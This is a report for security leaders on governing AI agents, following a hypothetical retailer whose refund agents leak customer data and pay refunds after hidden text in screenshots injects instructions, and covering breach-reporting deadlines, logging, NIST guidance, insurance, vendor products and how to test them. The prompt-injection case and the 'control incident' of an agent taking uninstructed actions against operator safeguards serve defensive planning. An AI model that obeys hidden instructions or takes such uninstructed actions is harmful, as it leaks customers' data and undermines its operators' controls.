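AI agents have no legal role, and a company can't shift the blame onto them. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave them wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

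Whether the delivery supplier must tell the retailer about the leak depends on its role under the GDPR. If the supplier is the retailer's processor, it must report the breach to the retailer without undue delay. If it is a separate controller, it must notify its own data protection authority and, if the risk is high, the people affected, but the GDPR's breach rules do not require it to tell the retailer. The retailer should therefore set a deadline for reporting breaches in the contract, whatever the supplier's role.

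The first breach occurred when the retailer's agent disclosed data to the delivery supplier without authorization, and the second when the supplier's agent disclosed some of that data to another shop. If the leak had stopped at the supplier, and the supplier had reliably deleted the data, the retailer might have concluded that any risk to customers was unlikely and that it didn't need to notify the authority. The retailer would still have had to document the breach.

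| Who has to tell whom | Clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery supplier to its data protection authority (GDPR) | Monday 11:00 | Thursday 11:00 |
| Delivery supplier to its cybersecurity authority (NIS2), if the incident is significant | Monday 11:00 | Early warning by Tuesday 11:00, notification by Thursday 11:00, final report a month later |
| Retailer to its data protection authority (GDPR) | Tuesday 15:00 | Friday 15:00 |
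| Retailer to its customers (GDPR), if they face a high risk | When the retailer reaches that conclusion | Without undue delay |
| Retailer to investors, if the SEC's rules cover it | When managers decide the incident is material, say on Thursday | Wednesday of the next week |

The AI Act doesn't require an additional report because the workflow is not high-risk, and DORA doesn't require one because neither company is a financial firm. NIS2 probably doesn't apply to the retailer either, unless the retailer also runs a marketplace for other sellers.

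It is debatable when the retailer's notification period began. European data protection authorities treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first. The retailer's trace has contained the evidence since Thursday, but an unread record probably does not count as awareness. It would be much harder for the retailer to claim it was unaware if an employee had seen an alert on Friday and closed it without investigating. Better monitoring can therefore make the notification period start earlier, but a company that deliberately avoided looking would risk breaching its duty to have appropriate security.

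If the EU adopts the 96-hour limit, the retailer's deadline will move to Saturday at 15:00. The higher reporting threshold would matter more, because the retailer would need to know a good deal about 1,200 people to decide whether to report at all. A leaked address is a minor problem for most customers but is serious for somebody in hiding.

A company may also have to report the same facts to several authorities. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises a plan for companies to report once, through a single EU entry point. Hickman (2026), a lawyer at White & Case, expects limited benefit because the entry point will not cover every reporting duty. He also says many companies that file a notice risk parallel proceedings in different countries. Member states' governments prefer national entry points, according to White.

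### When full traces conflict with data minimisation

The retailer's notice must give, if possible, the approximate number of people affected and the kinds of data involved. How well the retailer can do this depends on the records it kept. Suppose the support agent sent 9,000 queries between Thursday and Tuesday.

| What the retailer kept of each query | What it can tell the authority |
|---|---|
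| Time and trace identifier | Up to 9,000 customers may be affected |
| Also the length and the list of fields | 1,200 queries contained extra text |
| The full text | Whose data left, and exactly what it was |

The full text of an agent's logs gives the best record of what it did, but Article 5 of the GDPR gives reasons both to keep and to delete that text. A company must be able to demonstrate compliance, which favors keeping it, but must also limit personal data to what is necessary for the purpose and restrict how long it keeps that data. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but this does not resolve the conflict because the minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

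If the retailer had kept full messages only for disputed or unusual refunds, an otherwise sensible policy, it would have deleted the text it needed, because the 1,200 refunds looked normal and no customer had complained.

A better compromise is to keep the length and fields of every message to an outside company, and the full text for a short time, say 30 days, in an encrypted store that few people can open. That would be long enough for a leak discovered after five days, but not for one like the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI took at least ten weeks to report. In that case, the retailer would have to warn everyone whose query contained extra text. The retailer has to choose a period and write down its reasons. It also needs a way to find one customer's data in the traces, because customers can ask for copies or deletion.

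### Do existing frameworks already cover agents?

Many security professionals think agents need no new rules. Their argument runs:

1. An agent is software that runs on ordinary IT systems.
2. Existing laws and security frameworks apply to IT systems whatever technology they use.
3. They therefore apply to agents.
4. A company that follows them properly needs no separate framework for agents.

The first three steps are well supported. The GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach is the same whether an employee or an agent leaked the data. NIST designed its Risk Management Framework, a general process for securing information systems, to be technology neutral. A separate framework for agents would give companies a second set of audits, and some would pass those while neglecting basic security.

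The problem arises in step 4. Critics object that many controls assume a human user and produce records that do not show who delegated what. One way to test this objection is to apply an existing control, AU-3, to the refund for order 4417. AU-3 covers the content of audit records. It is part of NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US agencies must use and many companies borrow from.

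| What AU-3 asks for | Payment server's record |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Refund of €60 |
| When | 10:02:24 |
| Where | Payment server |
| Source | Billing agent's account |
| Outcome | Paid |
| Identity of people or things associated with the event | Billing agent, order 4417 |

An auditor could reasonably pass this record, although it names neither customer 812 nor the support agent. A stricter auditor could object that both are "associated with the event". The catalogue lets an organisation require additional information, but it doesn't specify what a good record of delegation contains.

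Separation of duties has a similar gap. Companies often require one person to prepare a large payment and another to approve it. Two agents with separate accounts could formally satisfy that rule even if they run on the same model and both misread the same sentence.

Existing controls cover AI agents, but a company cannot apply them unchanged. Someone has to decide what each control requires when the user is an agent acting for somebody else.

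### What US agencies have published

NIST has a project to do that work. An overlay is a selection of controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's page, lists five planned uses, including single agents and multi-agent systems. NIST renamed the project in October 2026 because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". The term does not describe a system's capability, so "SI agent" in these documents means the same as "AI agent".

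Neither agent overlay was available when NIST updated the page on 20 October. The only overlay text there was a January outline for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will fail. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to release the volume on single and multiple agents last and to finalize the whole series in 2027 if resources allow. NIST had intended to release the first drafts for comment by the end of June 2026.

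The outline takes an existing control, such as least privilege, and expands the explanation to cover "users, services, models, and pipelines". It also assumes that the organisation already has NIST's baseline controls for moderate-impact systems. The overlays will therefore add to an existing security programme, and a company without one will get little from them. NIST lets organisations use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

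The retailer could act before 2027 by adding a sentence to its own logging policy that requires every payment record to name the customer, each agent in the chain and the task.

A second publication, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. NIST, NSA and CISA issued it in October, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and say it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

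Its main new concept is the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or security measures. Actions that follow from a prompt injection count as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. If the support agent pasted the messages because of its new model, the leak could be a control incident. If it was following hidden instructions in a screenshot, the leak would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The harm to customers is the same in both cases, but the repairs differ, so the retailer needs the trace to tell which one occurred.

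The document also defines near-misses, which a company could record before anything goes wrong. Several of its practices suit retailers as well as AI laboratories, including running drills, setting criteria for incident severity, and giving outsiders a channel for reports. Others, such as restricting ways to copy a model's weights, matter only to organisations that hold the weights.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims exposed. They include coordinating with affected parties, but they are voluntary, so a company harmed by someone else's agent can't count on being warned.

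### Who owns an agent

In the Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenues above $500 million, 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision, Pogorelec reports. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems. The survey doesn't show that speed caused these problems, since it covers many kinds of AI and relies on what managers know about their own teams.

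Of the same respondents, 87% said AI projects need quicker authorisation, and 91% of those also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. These goals are compatible if most of the delay comes from sending every project through the same review.

Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reports on interviews by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some organisations still used reviews designed for six-month IT programmes, and some teams stopped asking for approval when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for it. Strict approval rules can therefore leave a company with more agents that nobody officially owns.

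The Brazilian bank Bradesco sorts projects by risk before reviewing them. It asks, among other things, whether a project uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must be involved. The combination of answers determines the project's risk level and controls. Only 24% of European businesses in a survey commissioned by AWS had any documented approach to responsible AI use. AWS sells AI services and benefits if companies approve projects faster, but its evidence on slow reviews is believable because it comes from executives describing their own organisations.

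AWS's report argues that people should stay accountable for outcomes, but a company still has to decide which people. For the refund workflow, the head of customer service could own the decision to pay refunds automatically, because that department gets the benefit and knows what a normal refund looks like. The finance department could own the €100 limit. The CISO could set minimum rules for access and records and be able to stop the agents. The legal department could be responsible for meeting the reporting deadlines, with a named deputy for weekends. If the CISO were accountable for everything, the departments that gain from the agents would have little reason to limit them.

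### Can a CISO be personally liable?

According to Pogorelec, 92% of CISOs in the Trellix survey said their accountability for insider incidents had grown over the year, 69% worried about their own liability, and 74% said their board doesn't clearly understand the risk. The legal record so far is narrower than these worries.

In the best-known case, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after hackers took data on about 57 million users and drivers. Uber had paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for honest researchers while regulators were examining the company's security. Sullivan received three years' probation and a fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

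The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, in 2023, after Russian hackers used the company's product to reach its customers. The agency accused both of misleading investors about the company's security. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024 but let claims about a security statement on the company's website proceed. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025.

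Both cases were about what a security executive allegedly hid or misstated, rather than merely a failure to stop an attack. Neither involved an AI agent, but they suggest that a CISO takes a bigger personal risk by signing a statement that "all agents operate with least privilege" than by telling the board that some don't. Fewer than half of the CISOs in Okta's survey were confident that they could identify all their agents, so many would struggle to support such a statement.

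A Delaware court held in 2023 that company officers, and not just directors, have a duty of oversight, so shareholders could sue an officer who ignored clear warnings in bad faith, though that is hard to prove. In Europe, NIS2 requires the management body to approve and oversee security measures and allows its members to be held liable. A CISO who isn't on that body is less directly exposed, but should keep copies of the warnings they give it. The job title doesn't guarantee coverage under the company's liability insurance for directors and officers, so that is worth checking too.

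### How insurers treat losses caused by agents

Most insurance wording predates agents, so cover depends on how an insurer reads terms such as "unauthorised".

| Loss | Where the retailer might claim | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in screenshots leads the billing agent to pay out €25,000 | Cyber or crime policy | Whether an agent with valid permissions acted without authority |
| The billing agent pays €25,000 in duplicate refunds, with no attacker | Possibly none | Whether there was any security failure or fraud |
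| Customers sue over leaked addresses | Cyber policy | Whether it covers a supplier's systems; any exclusion for AI |

The duplicate refunds may be the hardest to insure, although the amount is the same, because cyber policies typically cover security failures and crime policies cover losses caused by dishonest people. For losses that involve neither, the retailer's own daily cap may be the only protection.

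Some insurers have moved to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. They would not necessarily use the exclusion in every policy. Insurers mainly fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once.

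Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Since 2025, the start-up Armilla has offered policies through Lloyd's of London that can pay when an AI product performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such policies require a baseline measurement of performance, which is easier to produce for an agent that extracts text from screenshots than for one told to resolve complaints.

An insurer may also dispute a claim over answers on the application form. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the manufacturer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel it. If an application asks whether the retailer limits and logs all its agents, the CISO should check the answer against the inventory before anyone signs the form.

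## What established and specialist security vendors sell

Vendors sell products that find a company's agents, limit them and record what they do. Product names are a poor guide to function, since one vendor's "AI firewall" may do the same job as another's "guardrails". *The New Security Agenda* (Trent, 2026) reports up to 43 vendors in some categories. Products are easier to compare by what they do, where they sit in the workflow and what they miss.

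### Seven functions

Discovery products find agents on employees' devices, in cloud accounts and in network traffic. The website for Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) describes how one specialist does this, using a browser extension and a program on employees' computers, plus connections to the platforms where developers build agents. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, identifies AI features on its customers' sites by their behaviour, because a product search can use a language model without a chat window. This method needs a fair amount of traffic, so it can miss rarely used features. Neither method would list the agents on the delivery supplier's own servers.

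Identity products give each agent an account, permissions and credentials. Software Analyst's *Emerging Agentic Identity Access Platforms (AIAP)* divides the work into four phases: making an inventory, turning an intended task into permissions, supplying credentials, and enforcing limits while the agent runs. Some products add the credential to a request on its way to the tool, so the agent never holds it. The main blind spot is an agent that uses an employee's access. Trent reports that older controls cannot distinguish such an agent from the employee.

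A gateway checks only the tool calls that pass through it. The Cloud Security Alliance published a start-up's description of a gateway that refuses any call its rules don't permit. It can also change a call, require further approval or postpone the decision. The gateway receives only structured fields, so wording that misleads a model doesn't affect the gateway's rules. But a misled agent can still put false values in those fields, such as the order number of a parcel that did arrive.

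Content filters check the text entering and leaving a model. Trend Micro (2025) sells one as a service that a company's software calls to block malicious requests and catch sensitive data in answers. In the refund workflow, a filter belongs in front of the support agent, because the faint text in the screenshot never reaches the billing agent.

Some products test an agent by attacking it before release, which vendors call red teaming. Vendors often advertise the size of their attack libraries, but the numbers are not comparable. Protect AI's Recon had 450 simulated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Dreadnode's platform runs more than 100 attack methods, according to *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026), and Akto advertises over 4,000 "probes". One method can produce many probes, so Akto's library doesn't necessarily cover more ground. These tests don't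 cover changes a supplier makes after release unless the company tests again.

Misuse detection compares what agents do with rules or with their normal behaviour. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) describes an open rule language for detecting attacks that show up only across a sequence of actions that look harmless individually. A retailer might write a rule that flags an agent if it reads an attachment, changes a customer's address and orders a replacement in one run. The rule works only if the records of all three steps reach the same place, and it can't match until the third step, after the address has changed.

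The last function is recording what agents do and responding to problems. Fiddler's software traces decisions across agents, flags made-up answers and produces records for audits. CrowdStrike, which is buying Fiddler, has also announced an "AI Kill Switch" that operates outside the model, so the agent can't get around it with anything it writes. A switch like this can stop only agents whose machine, credentials or traffic it controls. The retailer could use it to stop the billing agent but not the delivery supplier's agent.

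### Who sells what

theCUBE Research's *The ART of Taming Agents* described two camps in late 2025: large vendors that were extending older platforms, and start-ups with products made for AI. Cloud and model providers are a third source. Wong (2026), in *Big Tech’s AI security launches preview the 2027 defense playbook*, reports launches from AWS, Microsoft and Google that include verifiable agent IDs. Google also added controls for agents that hunt threats and fix software flaws, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*.

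The table gives examples and is not a ranking.

| Function | Established vendors | Specialist vendors | Cloud or model providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding agents | CrowdStrike, Cloudflare | Akto, Zenity | Lists of agents on the provider's own platform |
| Managing identity | Palo Alto Networks, Delinea | Astrix (bought by Cisco), Oasis Security | Agent IDs |
| Checking tool calls | Palo Alto Networks, F5 | Akto, Lasso Security | Gateways for agents on the provider's platform |
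| Filtering content | Trend Micro, Akamai | Lakera (bought by Check Point), Lasso Security | Filters around the model |
| Testing before release | CrowdStrike | Mindgard, Straiker | Tests of the model, but usually not of a customer's workflow |
| Detecting misuse | Cisco, Darktrace | Zenity, Straiker | Google, through its subsidiary Wiz |
| Recording and responding | Splunk, CrowdStrike | Fiddler (sale to CrowdStrike pending), Akto | Logs of activity on the provider's platform |

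The labels "traditional" and "next-generation" describe security vendors better than they describe products. BCG (2026), a consultancy, lists CrowdStrike as an incumbent and Darktrace as a start-up, although CrowdStrike dates from 2011 and Darktrace from 2013. Trend Micro, founded in 1988, sells the same kind of filter as the start-ups. Some specialists' gateways block everything except what a rule permits, as firewalls have done for decades. theCUBE Research calls AI gateways the new firewalls and agent identity the successor to ordinary access management.

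A more useful question is what a product can block and what information it has to base that on. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) describes two products with opposite weaknesses. F5's product sits in the traffic path and can block requests, but it has little information about what the agent is supposed to do. Zenity's has that information but can enforce limits only as far as its integrations with each platform allow. A CISO could ask any vendor which of these weaknesses its product has.

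### What acquisitions did to the products

Established vendors have been buying specialists quickly. Kovacs (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, counted 37 deals across the whole cybersecurity industry in October 2026 alone. These are some of the main purchases of AI security specialists:

| Buyer | Specialist | Date | What the buyer did or plans to do with the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Announced April 2025 | Built it into its own AI security product, Prisma AIRS |
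| CrowdStrike | Pangea | Announced September 2025 | Planned to add it to its Falcon platform |
| Check Point | Lakera | Announced September 2025 | Planned to combine its testing and filtering with Check Point's platform |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | Announced September 2025, since completed | Renamed it F5 AI Guardrails and F5 AI Red Team |
| Palo Alto Networks | Portkey | Completed May 2026 | Is making it the gateway in Prisma AIRS |
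| CrowdStrike | Fiddler and Dreadnode | Announced November 2026 | Plans to rename Fiddler Falcon Observe |
| F5 | Zenity | Announced December 2026 | Plans to combine it with F5's traffic controls |

The acquisition details come largely from the buyers, including CrowdStrike, Check Point, F5 and Palo Alto Networks, whose *Securing and Governing AI Agents At Scale Through A Unified AI Gateway* (2026) covers Portkey. CrowdStrike's November deals and F5's purchase of Zenity had not closed by early December. Fortinet also bought a specialist, according to Kerravala's *Fortinet’s Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation* (2026).

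For some customers, a sale changes little at first. F5 replaced CalypsoAI's logo and renamed its "scanners" "guardrails", according to its February 2026 release notes (F5, 2026), which is mostly a nuisance for customers whose internal instructions use the old names. Protect AI's products changed more. Six months after the sale was announced, Palo Alto Networks released a version of Prisma AIRS with separate modules for agent security, red teaming and model security (SiliconANGLE, *Palo Alto Networks introduces Prisma AIRS 2.0, Cortex Cloud 2.0 and AgentiX*, 2025), so customers who wanted only one tool now had to deal with a platform.

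Users of free software can lose out too. Protect AI had published LLM Guard, an open-source set of more than 35 filters that many developers built into their applications. Ben, who writes for the competing vendor Grepture, says that development slowed after the sale and that the project was archived in July 2026. Anyone can still use the archived code, but nobody is updating it against new attacks.

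The worst case so far involves QRadar, a conventional security product that collects security logs and searches them for signs of an intrusion. IBM announced in September 2024 that Palo Alto Networks had completed its purchase of the QRadar cloud services. Seven months later, Palo Alto Networks announced that it would end them. Its *End of Life Summary* gives the date as 14 April 2026, so customers had a year to move.

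Choosing a large vendor does not remove this risk. In November 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, itself one of the largest security vendors, for $43.9 billion. *CrowdStrike To Acquire Zscaler In $43.9B Blockbuster Cybersecurity Deal* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the companies expect to close the deal between August 2027 and January 2028, so customers may not know for some time how it will affect them. Vendors also replace their own products. Palo Alto Networks stopped selling one line of firewalls on 1 November and directs customers to its AI Runtime Firewall, though it will support the old line until 2029 (Palo Alto Networks, 2026).

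### Four approaches to buying

Consolidating on established vendors makes most sense for a CISO whose staff already have too many products to run. If one vendor protects both laptops and the network, an investigator can compare what an agent did on a device with the connections it made. CrowdStrike plans to offer this, along with a single contract, after it buys Zscaler (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*). When identity, data and detection products come from separate vendors, they often don't exchange information in real time (Software Analyst, *The Convergence of AI and Data Security*).

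The main problem with consolidation is that a vendor good at protecting laptops may be mediocre at controlling agents. An analysis in SiliconANGLE (2025) concluded that no vendor can excel in every area of security, particularly new ones. Moving to a platform also takes time and work, and the company may have to pay for its old products until the move is finished.

Specialists are better at handling one of the hardest problems, which is an agent taking a permitted action that serves the wrong purpose. Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, explained the purchase of Zenity, a specialist, by writing that "a perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action." F5 probably wouldn't pay about $700 million for something its own products already did.

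In *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), KuppingerCole analyst Jonathan Care predicts that model scanning and most tools for checking AI configurations will become features of larger platforms. Care thinks standalone detection of prompt injection is also "on borrowed time". The products Care expects to last are those that decide, while an agent runs, what it may do and on whose behalf. If Care is right, a CISO should pay for a specialist's filter only on terms that make it cheap to replace in a year or two.

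Relying on the provider's own controls avoids adding another company to the chain. The provider runs the platform, so it can check a model's input and stop a tool call before it leaves the platform. A company that builds all its agents on one cloud may need little else. But the refund workflow runs across a software supplier, the retailer's own systems and a delivery supplier, and no provider's controls cover all three. A provider also has a commercial reason to overstate the safety of its own platform, and it may be slow to notice failures, as OpenAI was with the Medicare intrusion.

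The fourth approach is to redesign permissions and workflows before buying anything. A limit set in the payment server works whichever product the company buys later. A gateway enforces only the rules written for it, so a company that hasn't decided who may refund what will pay for one that lets nearly everything through. Published frameworks can help with the redesign. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* offers 39 controls in six domains and argues that they closely match the Australian Signals Directorate's guide, though Forrester also sells advice on using them.

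A company can't redesign agents it hasn't found, or agents that a supplier runs. Redesign also takes developers' time, and other departments will keep switching on agents in the meantime. Redesign is still the best place to start for agents that move money or read personal data, except that discovery tools can be worth buying first because they show which agents need it.

Analysts who don't sell security products mostly doubt that one purchase will be enough. KuppingerCole's *Securing and Governing AI* argues that the problem is too broad for any one type of control or any one provider. theCUBE Research agrees that no single vendor has a complete answer, but expects integrated platforms to have a significant long-term advantage.

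### What CISOs say they will buy

*The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026) surveyed 100 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in the sector. Among them, 87% expected their security spending to increase, and all seven of the most popular initiatives for 2027 involved AI. Much of this work uses AI to help defenders rather than securing agents. The initiative with the most first-place votes was automating the security department's own operations.

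In Trent's summary of the same survey, about 45% of respondents planned to buy or upgrade security for their internal agents within 12 months. 44% said they look first to their existing platform, and 21% to a vendor built around AI. With 100 respondents, each of these figures could be off by up to ten points, but the gap between the last two is too wide to be chance. An investor in start-ups would not want this result, which makes it more believable. Start-ups won business mainly by filling a gap the existing vendor couldn't (47%), and many buyers were signing short contracts while they kept comparing products.

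The results of a survey by Akto, itself a specialist vendor, are much more favorable to specialists. Of more than 100 CISOs, security leaders and architects, 94% planned to evaluate platforms built for agents. This is compatible with the a16z result, because evaluating a platform can mean watching a single demonstration. Akto also reports that 21% had a complete inventory of agents and that 79% lacked a policy for agent permissions and monitoring. These shares add up to exactly 100%, so they may be the same answers described in two ways, although a company can easily have a policy without an inventory.

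Another investor, Felicis, found in *CISOs Have Budget for AI Security* that 78% of CISOs had set aside a budget for securing AI, mostly between $100,000 and $1 million. It also found that 80% wanted to evaluate new start-ups and that respondents most often expected a start-up to build the dominant product. In BCG's March 2026 survey of 302 CISOs, respondents preferred the leading AI laboratories, followed closely by established platforms, with start-ups far behind. The two results do not contradict each other, because BCG asked about security products that use AI, such as software that sorts alerts, and its results are weak evidence about who should secure a company's agents.

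Research firms also disagree about whether companies are cutting the number of vendors they use. In March, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported data from the research firm ETR showing that the desire for the best product in each category had fallen to a two-year low as a reason for adding a supplier. The Futurum Group found that more organisations planned to add vendors than to consolidate. Both findings could be right if companies are dropping older products and adding one or two for AI.

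Having more security products doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. *Vorlon survey finds SaaS AI security gaps among CISOs* (Williams, 2026) reports on a survey of 500 American CISOs. Their organisations used 13 dedicated security tools on average, and 99.4% had at least one incident in 2025 involving AI or cloud software. Vorlon sells protection against such incidents. The survey doesn't show that the tools failed, because companies with more to protect probably buy more tools and have more incidents.

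### What the retailer still needs

The retailer may already own ordinary security products: laptop protection software, an identity system, a log store, and alerts on unusual payments. If so, it can check what each one does against the refund workflow before talking to a vendor.

| Function | What the retailer already has | What is missing | Does it need a new product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding agents | Laptop software; a list of OAuth grants | Agents that departments switch on inside purchased software | Possibly |
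| Managing identity | Directory and authorisation server | Tokens limited to one customer and one order | Probably not; IT can configure them |
| Checking tool calls | MCP servers; the €100 limit | One refund per order; a check of the delivery status | No; developers can add both to the payment server |
| Filtering content | The software supplier's filters | A two-field form for questions to the delivery supplier | No |
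| Testing before release | Test copies of the retailer's own agents | Tests of all four agents together | Possibly, but the suppliers also have to take part |
| Detecting misuse | Alerts on unusual payments | Rules that link several agents' actions | Not at first; the log store may support such rules |
| Recording and responding | Records from its own two agents; a halt at the payment server | The software supplier's four records and the delivery supplier's one | No; the contracts have to provide them |

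The biggest gap is the five missing records, which no product can supply. A clause in the software supplier's contract would help the retailer more than a specialist vendor's recorder.

Discovery tools are the strongest candidate for the retailer's budget, because none of its existing products would reliably have found marketing's fifth agent. But a trial of a month or two might be enough to learn whether the retailer has five unknown agents or fifty. Another retailer, with hundreds of agents that its own developers built, could reasonably buy a gateway first.

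### The costs of another product

A security product needs privileged access to work. Customers' messages, addresses and payment requests pass through a gateway, and a product that supplies credentials holds those for several systems. An intruder who broke into either would bypass the separation the retailer created by giving each agent narrow permissions. The vendor usually becomes another processor under the GDPR.

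Security products that agents' work passes through can also stop that work when they fail. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update, not an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If a gateway goes down, the retailer has to choose between halting refunds and letting them through unchecked. It should decide before an outage, and the choice may well differ by task. For example, it might stop payments but let agents keep reading delivery dates.

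Overlapping alerts take up staff time. If the support agent reads 1,000 messages a day, and a filter, a gateway and a detection product each wrongly flag 1% of them, staff get up to 30 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, 30 alarms take seven and a half hours, or one employee's working day. When all three products flag the same ten messages, the work shrinks only if someone has connected the products, which is why buyers in Futurum's research complain so much about integration.

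Lock-in builds up slowly. After two years, the retailer may have hundreds of rules in one vendor's format, a long history of traces and a detection system trained on the normal behaviour of the retailer's agents. Rules in an open language and traces in OpenTelemetry's format are easier to move to another vendor. The detection system's training probably can't be moved at all, so a replacement would start with weeks of poor alerts.

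A vendor's standard terms give customers some protection if it discontinues a service. Under a 2024 version of Palo Alto Networks' *End of Life Policy*, the company tries to give six months' notice before it stops selling a cloud service. It then runs the service until each customer's subscription ends and helps with migration for six months after that. A customer with two years left on its subscription therefore has much more time to prepare than one with two months left. The short contracts that many CISOs now prefer give less of this protection, although they make it easier to leave a disappointing product.

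Before it signs with a small vendor, the retailer could ask for:

- the right to end the contract without a penalty if the vendor changes owner;
- at least 12 months of service after any notice that the product will end;
- export of all rules and traces in a documented format;
- a limit on price increases at renewal;
- deletion of the retailer's data on exit, with written confirmation.

A start-up that needs customers may agree to most of this, while a large vendor may refuse to change its standard terms. If the retailer leaves, it also has to revoke every token and account the product used. Otherwise its former vendor, perhaps under a new owner, could still read messages from the retailer's customers.

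## How to test whether an agent security product works

Good contract terms make a bad purchase easier to undo, but avoiding one is cheaper. To avoid one, the retailer needs to know how much harm a product prevents in the workflow where the company will use it (its efficacy) and how much it disrupts ordinary work. Five measures cover most of this.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example from the refund workflow |
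|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Attacks caught ÷ all attacks | 19 of 20 screenshots with hidden instructions |
| False alarm rate | Legitimate actions flagged ÷ all legitimate actions | 10 of 1,000 honest complaints |
| Coverage | Actions the product can inspect ÷ all actions | 4 of the 9 steps in a refund |
| Added delay | Time with the product − time without it | 18 seconds instead of 16 |
| Tasks still completed | Legitimate tasks finished correctly, with and without the product | 940 of 1,000 refunds instead of 960 |

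A detection rate means nothing without the false alarm rate at the same settings, because a product that flags everything catches every attack.

A high detection rate is less useful if the product inspects only some of an agent's steps. A gateway in front of the retailer's own systems can inspect four of the nine steps in a refund. If it catches 95% of the attacks it inspects, and attacks are spread evenly over the steps, it catches only 42% of all attacks. In practice attacks won't be spread evenly, and the payment is one of the four steps the gateway can inspect, so the retailer should also check which kinds of harm the product can stop.

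A check that takes 200 milliseconds at each of a refund's nine steps adds less than two seconds in total, but a request for human approval can add hours. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test protocol that counts approval requests separately and compares the tasks a protected agent completes with those an unprotected agent completes.

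Some controls increase the number of tasks an agent completes. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy layer for agents on 26 office tasks. GPT-4.1 completed 66.2% of them with the layer and 28.5% without it. The layer's IBM developers ran the test themselves and measured only completed tasks. Some of the policies included warnings about unreliable services in the benchmark. The result is decent evidence that better instructions help agents finish their work, but it doesn't show that the layer stops attackers.

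### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a large company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are malicious. A product that catches 95% of attacks raises 9.5 true alerts a day on average. The number of false alerts depends almost entirely on the legitimate calls:

| False alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.09% |
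| 0.01% | About 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

In general, if b is the share of calls that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate:

share of alerts that are real = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

When attacks are rare, even a small error rate on legitimate calls produces far more false alerts than real ones, which is known as the base-rate problem. Suppose ten in a million calls are attacks and the product catches nine. At a 1% false alarm rate, only 0.09% of alerts are real, and catching all ten attacks would raise that share only to 0.10%. Even at a 0.01% false alarm rate, fewer than one alert in ten is real.

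Reviewing 10,000 false alerts a day at 15 minutes each would take more than 300 full-time staff. If the product blocked the calls automatically instead, 10,000 legitimate actions would fail every day.

Checking fewer calls is often easier than making the product more accurate. Suppose only 10,000 of the million daily calls move money or send data outside the company, and all ten attacks are among them. With a 1% false alarm rate, a product that checks only those calls raises about 100 false alerts a day, the same number as if it checked all million calls with a 0.01% rate. This works only if the company knows which calls can do harm, and an attack that begins with a harmless-looking call will get further before the product detects it.

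The retailer has less traffic but the same problem. With 1,000 messages a day and one attack a week, a 1% false alarm rate means 70 false alarms for each attack.

### Certificates, scores and star ratings

Vendors often offer other evidence instead of these measures, such as certificates. A certificate confirms that a product met a list of requirements when it was tested. 东方网's *中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that a Huawei firewall was among the first to pass a Chinese industry standard for AI firewalls. The article praises the product's precision but gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate, so a buyer can't work out how many alerts to expect.

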